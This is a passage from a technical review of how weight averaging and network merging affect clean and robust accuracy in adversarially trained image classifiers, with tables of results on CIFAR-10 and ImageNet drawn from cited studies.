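Both a small gain near the endpoints and a large loss at the midpoint can come from the same two effects. Suppose two networks have independent errors with variance v, and write u for λ(1 − λ). Mixing their predictions reduces the expected squared error to v(1 − 2u). Mixing their weights adds a mismatch of size qu, where q is the size of ½DᵀGD in the expansion. If the mismatch is unrelated to the networks' errors, the expected squared error is

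v − 2vu + q²u²

Near an endpoint, u is small, so the reduction in error, which grows with u, outweighs the increase, which grows with u². With v = 1 and q² = 11, the error falls from 1 to 0.91 at λ = 0.1 but rises to 1.19 at the midpoint.

The formula also predicts that less similar networks have smaller peaks that lie closer to the endpoints, and that networks with larger independent errors gain more. These predictions agree with the weaker results for unaligned ResNet-20 pairs and the stronger results early in training. They fit less well with the smaller gains that Kiss and colleagues found at 32 times the standard width, unless the errors of such wide networks are more alike. The formula also doesn't explain why an unrelated third network correctly classifies almost as many of the corrected images as the partner does. The model is too simple to settle the question, and it describes squared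 error, not accuracy. Beatrix Benkő worked on the problem in parallel with Kiss and colleagues and published *Quadratic effects of linear interpolation between permutation-aligned neural networks* in 2026.

Franke and colleagues merged networks of standard width, for which Kiss and colleagues found negligible peaks in ResNet-20. They merged the networks at the midpoint, where the mismatch and the benefit of averaging are both greatest, even if the mismatch hides the benefit on clean images. Averaging two networks' predictions also averages their slopes, which can make the classifier more robust. Suppose two networks classify an image with a margin of 1.5, and each margin changes by at most 3 per unit of perturbation. If their steepest directions are at right angles, the averaged margin is still 1.5 but its slope is only about 2.1, so the estimated distance to the boundary rises from 0.5 to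 0.71. But the distance doesn't change if the steepest directions are the same.

Attacking the averaged predictions of the same groups of networks would help separate these effects. If these ensembles were as robust as the merged networks at large ε and kept their clean accuracy, averaging would be a plausible source of the robustness, and mismatch would explain the lost accuracy. If the ensembles were no more robust than single networks, the gain would have to come from something specific to merged weights, such as their shrunken activations.

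## Averaging weights during adversarial training

Researchers who use adversarial training often average the weights from successive points in a single run, which are already close together. In the best-controlled comparison, this added about 1.5 percentage points to the network's robust accuracy and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged. With some ways of altering the training images, the gain is closer to five points. But averaging doesn't stop the network from overfitting to the attacks used in training.

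### Two ways to average one run

Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. Train a network until it is close to a good solution.
2. Continue with a fairly high learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that the weights keep moving around that solution.
3. Save the weights at regular intervals, for example after every pass through the training data.
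4. Return the plain average of the saved weights.

If a weight is 2, 3 and 7 in three saved states, its average is 4, and each state counts for a third.

An exponential moving average instead updates a running average after each training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ′ for their average and τ for the decay rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose τ is 0.9, the average of some weight is 2, and the weight jumps to 3 and stays there. The average moves to 2.1, then to 2.19, and reaches about 2.65 after ten steps. The state from k steps ago makes up a share (1 − τ)τᵏ of the average, so old states fade gradually and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. That is 10 steps for τ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps for τ = 0.999. With batches of 128 images, 1,000 steps are about 2.6 passes through CIFAR-10.

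The moving average usually has no influence on training and is used only as the final network. It takes little computation but requires memory for a second copy of the weights. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) report that this copy takes about 90 megabytes for a ResNet50, and that updating the average only once every 16 steps worked just as well.

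Networks with BatchNorm need one more step after averaging. The activation statistics stored during training don't match those of the averaged network, so they have to be measured again by running training images through it. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averages reaching very far back in training failed without this step and recovered fully with it. For adversarial training, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* that ordinary images worked about as well for this measurement as attacked images, which take a lot of compute to generate.

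The averaged states come from one training run, so their neurons need no alignment, and they are usually close enough that averaging their weights approximates averaging their predictions. The averaged model can still perform worse when the weights change quickly. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that the averaged model's robust accuracy dropped briefly after a sudden cut in the learning rate, because the average then mixed very different weights.

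### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. Rebuffi and colleagues say it starts shortly after the learning rate drops. Clean accuracy usually keeps improving, so tracking it doesn't reveal the overfitting.

The standard remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a separate validation set. More data also helps. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, robust overfitting disappeared.

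Early stopping also affects how averages are judged, because an average looks better when compared with the overfitted final checkpoint of a run than with the best checkpoint. The comparisons in the next two parts use the best checkpoint.

### How much averaging adds

Hwang and colleagues were among the first to test stochastic weight averaging in adversarial training. They averaged the weights from every step of the last four passes through the data. Unlike Izmailov and colleagues, they put the average back into the network after each pass and continued training from there.

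Returning the averaged weights to training is meant to avoid a problem with ensembles of separately trained networks. If each member trains on attacks against itself, the ensemble never trains on attacks that would fool it as a whole. If all members train on attacks against the ensemble, each one is weaker alone and they become more alike. When training resumes from the averaged weights, the attacks target nearly those same weights.

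Hwang and colleagues' method raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 58.2% under twenty-step PGD, and its clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.9%. Besides averaging weights, the method tripled the chance that a misclassified training image would appear in the next pass. A comparison of sampling methods suggests that averaging alone supplied about 3.1 points of the 5.6-point gain under ten-step PGD. The researchers didn't test the network against AutoAttack, but its accuracy hardly fell when they raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000.

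Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found smaller gains in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, where averaging was the only change and the attacks were stronger. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels in each layer, on images altered by ten-step PGD. They tested it with a mixture of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack, at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The last two columns are for training with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier.

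| Decay rate τ | Memory in steps | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 85.48% | 50.46% | 91.07% | 58.12% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 83.41% | 51.37% | 91.51% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 84.41% | 52.10% | 90.28% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 84.91% | 52.31% | 91.28% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 84.62% | 52.21% | 91.66% | 57.16% |

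Without extra images, the best averaged network had robust accuracy 1.5 points higher than the ordinary network and almost identical clean accuracy. The ordinary network's clean accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The figures in the first row come from ten runs and the others from the better of two, which may favour averaging slightly.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images, raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, a larger drop than with averaging. Removing weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points. Weight decay therefore contributed more than averaging, as it did in Franke and colleagues' experiment with merged networks.

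Averaging over too many steps can lower robust accuracy instead of raising it. With extra images, a decay rate of 0.999 lowered it by 1.25 points. Those runs had 19,500 steps instead of 78,000, so an averaging window of 1,000 steps covered 5% of training instead of 1.3%. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging in ordinary training on seven tasks and found that a window of about 1% of the run worked best. The best settings in Gowal and colleagues' table have windows of about 0.5% and 1% of their runs, so this rule may hold for adversarial training too.

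With averaging, it also mattered less when training stopped. The averaged network stayed near its highest robust accuracy for about 25 passes, while the ordinary network peaked briefly after a cut in the learning rate.

### Why the training images matter

Rebuffi and colleagues noticed that averaging weights helped some networks much more than others. They proposed that it works best when successive states of a network are equally robust but make different mistakes. If the states are getting worse, the average includes weak ones, and if they all make the same mistakes, averaging can't correct those mistakes.

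They tested this with TRADES and different ways of altering the training images, using the same type of network and attacks as Gowal and colleagues. With the usual random crops, which let robust overfitting occur, averaging raised robust accuracy only from 53.66% to 54.44%. With CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another and prevents robust overfitting, averaging raised it from about 52.5% to 57.5%. CutMix therefore gave slightly lower robust accuracy than crops when neither was averaged, but about three points higher when both were. With averaging, clean accuracy was also higher for CutMix (86.1%) than for crops (84.3%).

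Separate states of the CutMix run made different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three states with roughly equal robust accuracy and found that, on the 10,000 attacked test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35% robust accuracy, also well above a single network. Giving the weight average a longer memory always helped with CutMix. With crops, the best decay rate was 0.9925, and longer memories brought in too many overfitted states.

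This hypothesis fits less well with the result for unaltered training images, where averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%, the largest gain of the three. A network trained on unaltered images should overfit more than one trained on crops, so under this hypothesis it should have gained less.

Rebuffi and colleagues treat the weight average as an ensemble because adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But that usually means the networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, while treating the average as an ensemble requires the same for changes in the weights. A better reason to expect the weight average to behave like an ensemble is that successive states are close together.

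The clean accuracy of smaller networks did not benefit in the same way. With averaging in both cases, switching an 18-layer ResNet from crops to CutMix raised its robust accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same work, reports 64.20% robust accuracy for its best CIFAR-10 network. That network combined averaging and CutMix with images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images.

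### Averages of overfitted states

An exponential moving average gradually discounts weights from early in training, so it eventually contains only overfitted ones. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on cropped images, the averaged network's robust accuracy declined after they cut the learning rate, though more slowly than the ordinary network's.

In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) proposed using the median of each weight over the saved states instead of the mean. They argue that overfitting gives some weights abnormal values, which distort the mean but not the median. For example, if a weight is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0 in five states, the mean is 1.92 and the median is 1.2. The table gives their results for a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, at the best state and at the end of training.

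| Combination of states | Clean, best | Clean, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.23% | 80.50% | 45.62% | 41.99% |
| Mean | 86.57% | 84.21% | 52.79% | 49.88% |
| Median | 87.38% | 88.50% | 55.20% | 54.26% |

The mean lost 2.9 points of robust accuracy by the end of training, not much less than the ordinary network's 3.6, while the median lost only 0.9.

Hu and colleagues' figures overstate the benefit of averaging because their network without averaging was unusually weak. Gowal and colleagues reached 51.18% accuracy with the same architecture and no averaging, under attacks of similar strength. Against that baseline, the averaged network gains about 1.6 points instead of 7.2.

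It is unclear whether the median works by removing abnormal values. If a weight drifts steadily in one direction, its mean and median over the same states are equal. The median covered a growing set of states from the second half of training, so its advantage over a moving average could come partly from including older states. Hu and colleagues describe their mean as a moving average in one place and as an average that counts every state equally in another. Comparing the median with a mean that counts the same states equally would isolate the effect of abnormal values.

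### Sudden collapse in one-step training

Training on one-step attacks such as FGSM can fail much more abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to stronger attacks collapses within a single pass through the data, while the network still resists the one-step attack.

Averaging weights didn't prevent the loss of robustness in Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on one-step attacks that started from random points near each image. At the end of training, the ordinary network had 83.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The network using a moving average of its weights had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

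Jia and colleagues then left steps in which the training attack was too weak out of the average. For each batch, they divided the network's accuracy on attacked images by its accuracy on clean ones, and updated the average only if the ratio was below a threshold. This selective average reached 46.5% under AutoAttack and 83.6% clean accuracy. It probably worked mainly by preserving weights from before the collapse, much as early stopping would. PGD training of the same network reached 48.9% under AutoAttack and 82.7% clean accuracy, but took 265 minutes instead of 52.

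A moving average of the weights can stay robust for a while after the robustness of the current weights collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved both sets of weights every 100 steps of FGSM training. Over one 100-step interval, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under the same attack stayed between 44% and 46%. In 11 other CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 passes later in four runs and hadn't collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

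The difference from Jia and colleagues' result may arise because they tested the averaged weights at the end of training, when the average could have included weights from many collapsed states. BatchNorm is another possible cause, since Pan found that the averaged model lost its entire advantage unless its normalisation statistics were recomputed.

Pan repaired training by replacing the current weights with their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images fell by more than a set amount. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without these resets, but none collapsed with them, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. The resets required extra loss terms that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, and they failed with plain FGSM training. Pan attributes this failure to the weights drifting in a consistent direction, which moves the average too, whereas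 random drift mostly cancels out.

### The flatness explanation

Rebuffi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2021), who argue that averaged weights lie in flatter regions of the adversarial loss, where the loss changes little when the weights change. The best weights for training images are not quite the best for test images. In a flat region, this mismatch raises the test loss less, which should narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

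For example, suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½hw², where w is the weight and h is the curvature, and the test loss has the same shape but its minimum is shifted by 0.2. At the weight that minimizes the training loss, the test loss is ½h(0.2)², which is 0.2 for a curvature of 10 and 0.02 for a curvature of 1.

In this simple case, averaging lowers the loss but doesn't find a flatter region. If training bounces between w = −0.3 and w = 0.3, the average is at the bottom of the valley, where the curvature is still h. Averaging can reach a flatter region if the valley is asymmetric. Morales-Brotons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the loss often rises steeply on one side of a minimum and gently on the other. States then spread further along the gentle side, so their average lies there.

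Some evidence supports a link between flatness and robustness. Gowal and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2020) that perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. The method produced flatter loss surfaces and a robust accuracy of 56.17% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss around their median network and found it smoother than around an ordinary network.

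But flatness, like weight norms, is hard to compare between networks, because rescaling two layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions can leave its outputs unchanged. If the second layer's weights shrink tenfold, a fixed-size change to them has ten times the effect, so the loss looks sharper in those directions. Hu and colleagues scaled their weight changes to the length of the whole weight vector, which doesn't correct for differences between layers.

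How flat a region of weight space appears can also depend on the attack used to measure it. Pan interpolated linearly from the moving average to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the loss under the one-step attack used in training varied by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy under the stronger ten-step PGD attack fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

### What the theory assumes

Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, give a mathematical reason why averages should end up in flat regions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of images, so each step contains noise. Nitanda and colleagues build on earlier work showing that SGD on a loss f then behaves roughly like training on a smoothed loss:

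F(v) = average of f(v − ηε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is the noise in the gradient. For one weight and noise of variance σ², the smoothing adds about ½η²σ² times the curvature. Suppose ησ is 0.3, and the loss has a sharp minimum with value 0 and curvature 10, and a flat one with value 0.2 and curvature 1. After smoothing, the sharp minimum has a value of 0.45 and the flat one about 0.245, so the flat one is now lower.

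SGD itself keeps bouncing around the minimum of the smoothed loss, and the average of its states can get much closer. Nitanda and colleagues prove this under several assumptions:

- The original loss is twice differentiable and its curvature never exceeds a fixed limit.
- The noise has mean zero and limited variance, and is independent from step to step.
- The smoothed loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum, and its gradient is close to linear nearby.
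- The learning rate is small compared with the inverse of the largest curvature.

The benefit also requires SGD to stray far enough from the minimum for averaging to remove a meaningful error, but not so far that the smoothed loss stops looking like a simple bowl. To estimate how far SGD strays, Nitanda and colleagues also assume that the downhill direction from any point leads at least partly towards the minimum.

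The proof concerns ordinary loss, and adversarial training fits its assumptions less well. ReLU networks are not twice differentiable. The worst-case loss has additional kinks wherever the most harmful perturbation switches, even if the underlying loss is smooth. PGD also finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the gradient can be wrong on average as well as noisy. Even if averaging finds a flat minimum of the training loss, the theorem doesn't establish how robust the network will be on test images.

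Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Analysis for Finite Weight Averaging*, take another approach, based on stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the result, and a stable method has only a small expected gap between training and test loss. For a convex loss, meaning one with a single bowl-shaped valley, and a constant learning rate α, they bound the gap for an average of the last k states by

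(2αL²/n)(T − k/2)

where n is the number of training examples, T the number of steps, and L the largest rate at which the loss can change with the weights. The corresponding bound for plain SGD is 2αL²T/n.

Averaging over a realistic number of steps barely lowers the bound. In a run of 78,000 steps, averaging the weights over the last 1,564 (four passes through CIFAR-10) lowers it by 1%. Averaging over the whole run would halve it, but would include many poorly trained sets of weights.

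For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Wang and colleagues derive a tighter bound for averaging than for plain SGD when the learning rate is small and constant. When the learning rate decays during training, the bound for averaging can be worse. Most of the adversarial training runs described here lower the learning rate, so this theory doesn't predict the gains from averaging. A worse upper bound doesn't mean that averaging hurts, though, because both bounds can be far above the true gap. The analysis also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, but the worst-case loss has kinks that violate this assumption.

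### Learning rates and wrong labels

A simpler explanation is that averaging removes noise from the weights without the lower learning rate this would otherwise require. Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaged weights in ordinary training closely tracked a run whose learning rate had decayed faster. Averaging slightly improved final results on all seven tasks and reduced the computation needed to reach a target score by about 15%, but it couldn't fully replace learning rate decay.

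Averaging weights could matter more in adversarial training, where cutting the learning rate helps at first but then causes robust overfitting. Averaging would provide part of that initial benefit before the learning rate is cut.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues found a similar pattern when some training labels were wrong. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the images, then tested it on correct labels. A moving average of the weights, combined with early stopping, raised accuracy from 77.7% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.5% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100. With correct training labels, the gains for an 18-layer ResNet were only 0.4 and 0.9 points.

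On the mislabelled CIFAR-100 images, the averaged network's accuracy peaked halfway through training, while the learning rate was still high. It then fell to 55.5% as the learning rate decayed and the network memorised the wrong labels. Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute the memorisation to the decay, not to the longer training. They suggest that noisy steps prevent the network from fitting individual wrong labels, while averaging recovers the general pattern.

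As with robust overfitting, averaging delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. The parallel is only suggestive, because these experiments did not include adversarial attacks. A direct test would be to train adversarially at a constant learning rate and check whether the moving average still overfits.

### Use in current robust models

Averaging is still in regular use. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) lists exponential moving averages among the most common averaging methods in machine learning. Pan writes that the standard protocols for one-step adversarial training already keep such a moving average of the weights. A benchmark of 21 one-step methods uses a decay rate of 0.9995.

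It is less clear how much the most robust current models would lose without averaging. The controlled comparisons by Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues involve networks with robust accuracy below 60%, while the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%. The gain may not carry over to such models, since extra training images cut it from 1.5 points to 0.7 in Gowal and colleagues' experiment. But the CutMix results suggest that averaging helps more when training avoids robust overfitting. One could find out by retraining a leading model with the same data and settings and testing both the unaveraged weights and their moving average, each at its best checkpoint.

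## Mixing networks trained against different attacks

Averaging over a single adversarial training run combines networks that all learned to resist the same attack. Croce and colleagues mixed networks trained against different attacks, so that one could choose the balance between kinds of robustness after training. Most of these mixtures gain one kind of robustness, or clean accuracy, by giving up some of another. A few do better than that, but training jointly against the most dissimilar attacks is clearly better for resisting them all at once.

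A mixture should be compared with networks trained jointly on clean and attacked images. Suppose joint training gives 84% clean and 48% robust accuracy at one setting, and 88% and 44% at another. A mixture with 86% and 46% offers the same trade-off between the two accuracies. A mixture with 87% and 47% is better than that trade-off, and one with 86% and 43% is worse.

### One robust network and its copies

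The recipe has three steps:

1. Train one network adversarially against attacks in one norm.
2. Fine-tune copies of it briefly, each against attacks in another norm or on clean images.
3. Add up the networks' weights, using shares that sum to 1.

The copies are fine-tuned from the same network, so their units don't need to be aligned before mixing. Croce and colleagues found that this starting network should already be robust, because brief fine-tuning works poorly on an ordinary network.

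| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | ResNet50 or ViT-B16, an image transformer |
| Training of the first network | 200 passes | 300 passes |
| Fine-tuning of each copy | 10 passes | ⅓, 1 or 3 passes |

Croce and colleagues used the attack limits given in the first section, for example 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. In most tests, they attacked the mixtures with 40 steps of the self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack.

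Robust accuracy changed smoothly as the mix of two networks shifted. From a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks to its copy trained against ℓ1 attacks, it fell steadily under ℓ∞ attacks and rose under ℓ1 attacks. Croce and colleagues compared the mixtures with two kinds of joint training. MAX attacks each image in every norm and trains on whichever attack raises the loss most, while SAT picks one norm at random for each batch. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures did about as well as both methods when one of the two norms was ℓ2. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, which differ most, the mixtures did worse than both.

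The gap is largest for all three norms at once, where an image counts as robust only if it is classified correctly under every attack. The best mixture of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks on CIFAR-10 reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for MAX, and gave the ℓ2 network zero weight.

Mixing doesn't necessarily save computation either. With ten-step attacks, fine-tuning two copies takes about 22 gradient computations per batch, while joint training takes about 31 using MAX with three norms and only 11 using SAT. But mixing can produce each further compromise with just one more weighted sum, whereas joint training needs a new run for each.

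### Beating the specialist at its own attack

Some mixtures resisted an attack better than the network trained against it. On CIFAR-10, for example, mixtures of three networks had the highest robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

When Croce and colleagues mixed the original ℓ∞ network with its ℓ2 copy, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 was highest with a share of 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the copy. On ImageNet, the best share for the original was above 1, which gives the copy a negative share. For example, if a weight is 5 in the original and 4 in the copy, a share of 1.2 for the original gives 1.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.2, which is further from the copy's weight than the original's is.

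These are improvements over the specialist, but they don't support the idea that interpolation has a general smoothing effect. Such an effect should appear between the endpoints on both datasets, but on ImageNet the best network lay outside that range. The CIFAR-10 gain could also come from the ten extra passes of training, since averaging weights from different points in a single run also improves robustness. Fine-tuning a copy against the original ℓ∞ attack and mixing it the same way would show whether the change of norm matters.

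### Choosing a mixture from a few images

Croce and colleagues also used mixtures to adapt to natural shifts. They combined four ImageNet transformers, one for each norm and one fine-tuned on clean images, and tried more than 450 sets of shares between −0.4 and 1.4. For each variant of ImageNet, they picked the mixture that classified about 1,000 labelled images most accurately. The table shows some of the results. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-C contains corruptions such as blur and noise, and each image in Conflict Stimuli combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.

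| | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Conflict Stimuli | ImageNet-C | Mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.6% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞-robust network | 76.9% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| Averaged predictions of the four | 81.3% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| One mixture for all datasets | 82.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% | 66.8% | 59.5% |
| Best mixture for each dataset | 82.3% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 64.2% |

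The mean of 64.2% is taken over eight different networks, so it applies only to someone who knows which shift to expect and has labelled examples of it. About 100 images were enough to find a good mixture. A single mixture for all datasets did slightly worse than averaging the four networks' predictions, but needs only a quarter of the computation at test time.

The largest gain, on Conflict Stimuli, is probably somewhat overstated, because Croce and colleagues chose the mixture using all 1,280 images in that dataset and tested it on the same images. The five best mixtures on this dataset all gave the clean network a share of −0.4, the lowest value allowed. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting this network reduces the reliance on texture typical of ordinary networks. On ImageNet-C, the best mixtures gave the clean network a smaller share as the corruptions became more severe.

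### Trading robustness for clean accuracy

Mixing the ℓ∞-robust transformer with its clean copy also gave a smooth trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) gives exact figures for a related method that interpolates very few weights.

An image transformer represents each patch of a picture as a token, which is a list of numbers. It also processes a learned classification token alongside the patch tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one network with two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Each classification token has 768 weights, and the network uses the same remaining 86 million weights for both kinds of image.

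With the adversarial token, the network had 78.25% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 52.19% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. With the clean token, it had 83.76% clean accuracy and practically no robustness. In the table, λ is the share of the clean token. The last column shows the result of averaging the network's predictions from one run with each token.

| λ | Clean accuracy, mixed weights | Clean accuracy, mixed predictions |
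|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| 0.1 | 78.63% | 79.97% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 82.15% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 0.9 | 83.69% | 83.73% |
| 1 | 83.76% | 83.76% |

As the weights move from one network's to the other's, clean accuracy rises slowly at first, then by almost a point per tenth of the way around the middle, and hardly at all near the end. Robust accuracy falls smoothly over the same range. Going slightly past the endpoints raised clean accuracy by 0.05 points and robust accuracy by 0.07 points, which is about 25 and 35 of the 50,000 test images.

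Mixing therefore trades off clean accuracy against robust accuracy here, and training with two tokens makes the trade-off attractive. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on both kinds of image with a single token, the network lost all its robustness. With two tokens, the clean mode was 1.1 points more accurate than a network trained only on clean images. Sharing weights left the robust mode four points less robust than a network trained only on attacked images, which reached 56.19% robust accuracy and 76.88% clean accuracy.

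On natural shifts, the best mixture of tokens averaged 61.23% over the eight ImageNet datasets, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training. But the clean token alone already reached 61.18%.

Huang (2023), in *Adversarial Learned Soups*, an MIT thesis, mixed checkpoints fine-tuned from adversarially trained networks and found a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. Huang also learned the shares by adversarial training instead of trying a grid of values. If the merged weights are θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …, the effect of a small change in one share on the loss is

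∂L/∂wᵢ = ∇L(θ) · θᵢ

so the usual gradient computation also shows how to adjust the shares. In some cases, this gave a more robust network than grid search. It should be most useful for large soups, because the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of networks.

### Fine-tuning one unimportant layer

In RiFT, a method from Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, the robust network and its clean copy differ in a single layer. The method looks for the layer that matters least to robustness. For each layer i, it estimates

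max over Δ of R(θ + Δ) − R(θ)

where R is the loss on attacked images and Δ changes only that layer's weights, by at most 10% of their length. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the worst such change to the least critical layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. For the most critical layer, the loss rose by 12.94 and robust accuracy dropped by about 53 points.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the least critical layer on clean images for ten passes and interpolate between the original and fine-tuned weights. They choose the share of the fine-tuned weights that gives the highest clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. This share is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

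One reason to expect this to work is that interpolating a single layer causes no interference inside it. The layers before it are identical in both networks, so both versions of the layer receive the same input a, and

[(1 − λ)W_A + λW_B]a = (1 − λ)W_A a + λW_B a

exactly. When several layers differ, one network's weights also act on the other's activations.

Across three architectures, clean accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. The rule for choosing the share guarantees that robust accuracy under ten-step PGD stays the same, so the main finding is the size of the gain in clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that the method also preserves robustness under AutoAttack.

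The next table gives results for the 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, depending on which layers they fine-tuned.

| Fine-tuned layers | Clean | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |

Every version gained about two points of clean accuracy, and choosing the right layer kept robust accuracy about one point higher. Adding a second unimportant layer removed that advantage, probably because the method measures each layer's importance with all the others held fixed.

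This improves the trade-off slightly. Robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points early in the interpolation. The benefit shrinks when the original training already balances clean and robust accuracy well. After TRADES, for example, RiFT added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Merging during training

Instead of merging two finished networks, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, merge them repeatedly while they train. One network learns from clean images and the other from attacked images. After every step, a third network updates a moving average of the two:

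θ ← 0.999θ + 0.001[γθ_robust + (1 − γ)θ_clean]

After 75 passes through the data, both learners restart from this average every few passes, which keeps their weights close together. In the best schedule, with restarts every five passes, γ stayed at 1 until pass 80 and then fell to 0 by pass 120. The average therefore starts as a purely robust network and incorporates the clean learner's weights only near the end.

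The table compares the merged network with joint training on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two TRADES rows show results for training with a strong and a weak penalty.

| Training | ResNet18: clean | ResNet18: AutoAttack | Wide ResNet: clean | Wide ResNet: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Half clean, half attacked | 87.84% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
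| TRADES, strong | 83.91% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 52.19% |
| TRADES, weak | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

For the Wide ResNet, Generalist has the best results in the table on both measures. For ResNet18, strong TRADES is two points more robust than Generalist, but its clean accuracy is five points lower. Generalist seems to clearly improve the trade-off, and by more than RiFT does.

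Some of the gain may come from averaging over time, though. A moving average alone added about 1.5 points of robust accuracy in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, so the fairest comparison would be with joint training that uses the same kind of average. Wang and Wang also selected the best checkpoints on the test set, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

Their joint training results are a useful comparison for fine-tuning. For ResNet18, switching from only attacked images to an equal mix of clean and attacked images raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under twenty-step PGD by 3.8 points. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a similar network, clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 1.0. Brief fine-tuning on clean images, even without careful layer selection, may therefore sacrifice less robustness for the clean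 accuracy it gains than changing the training mix does.

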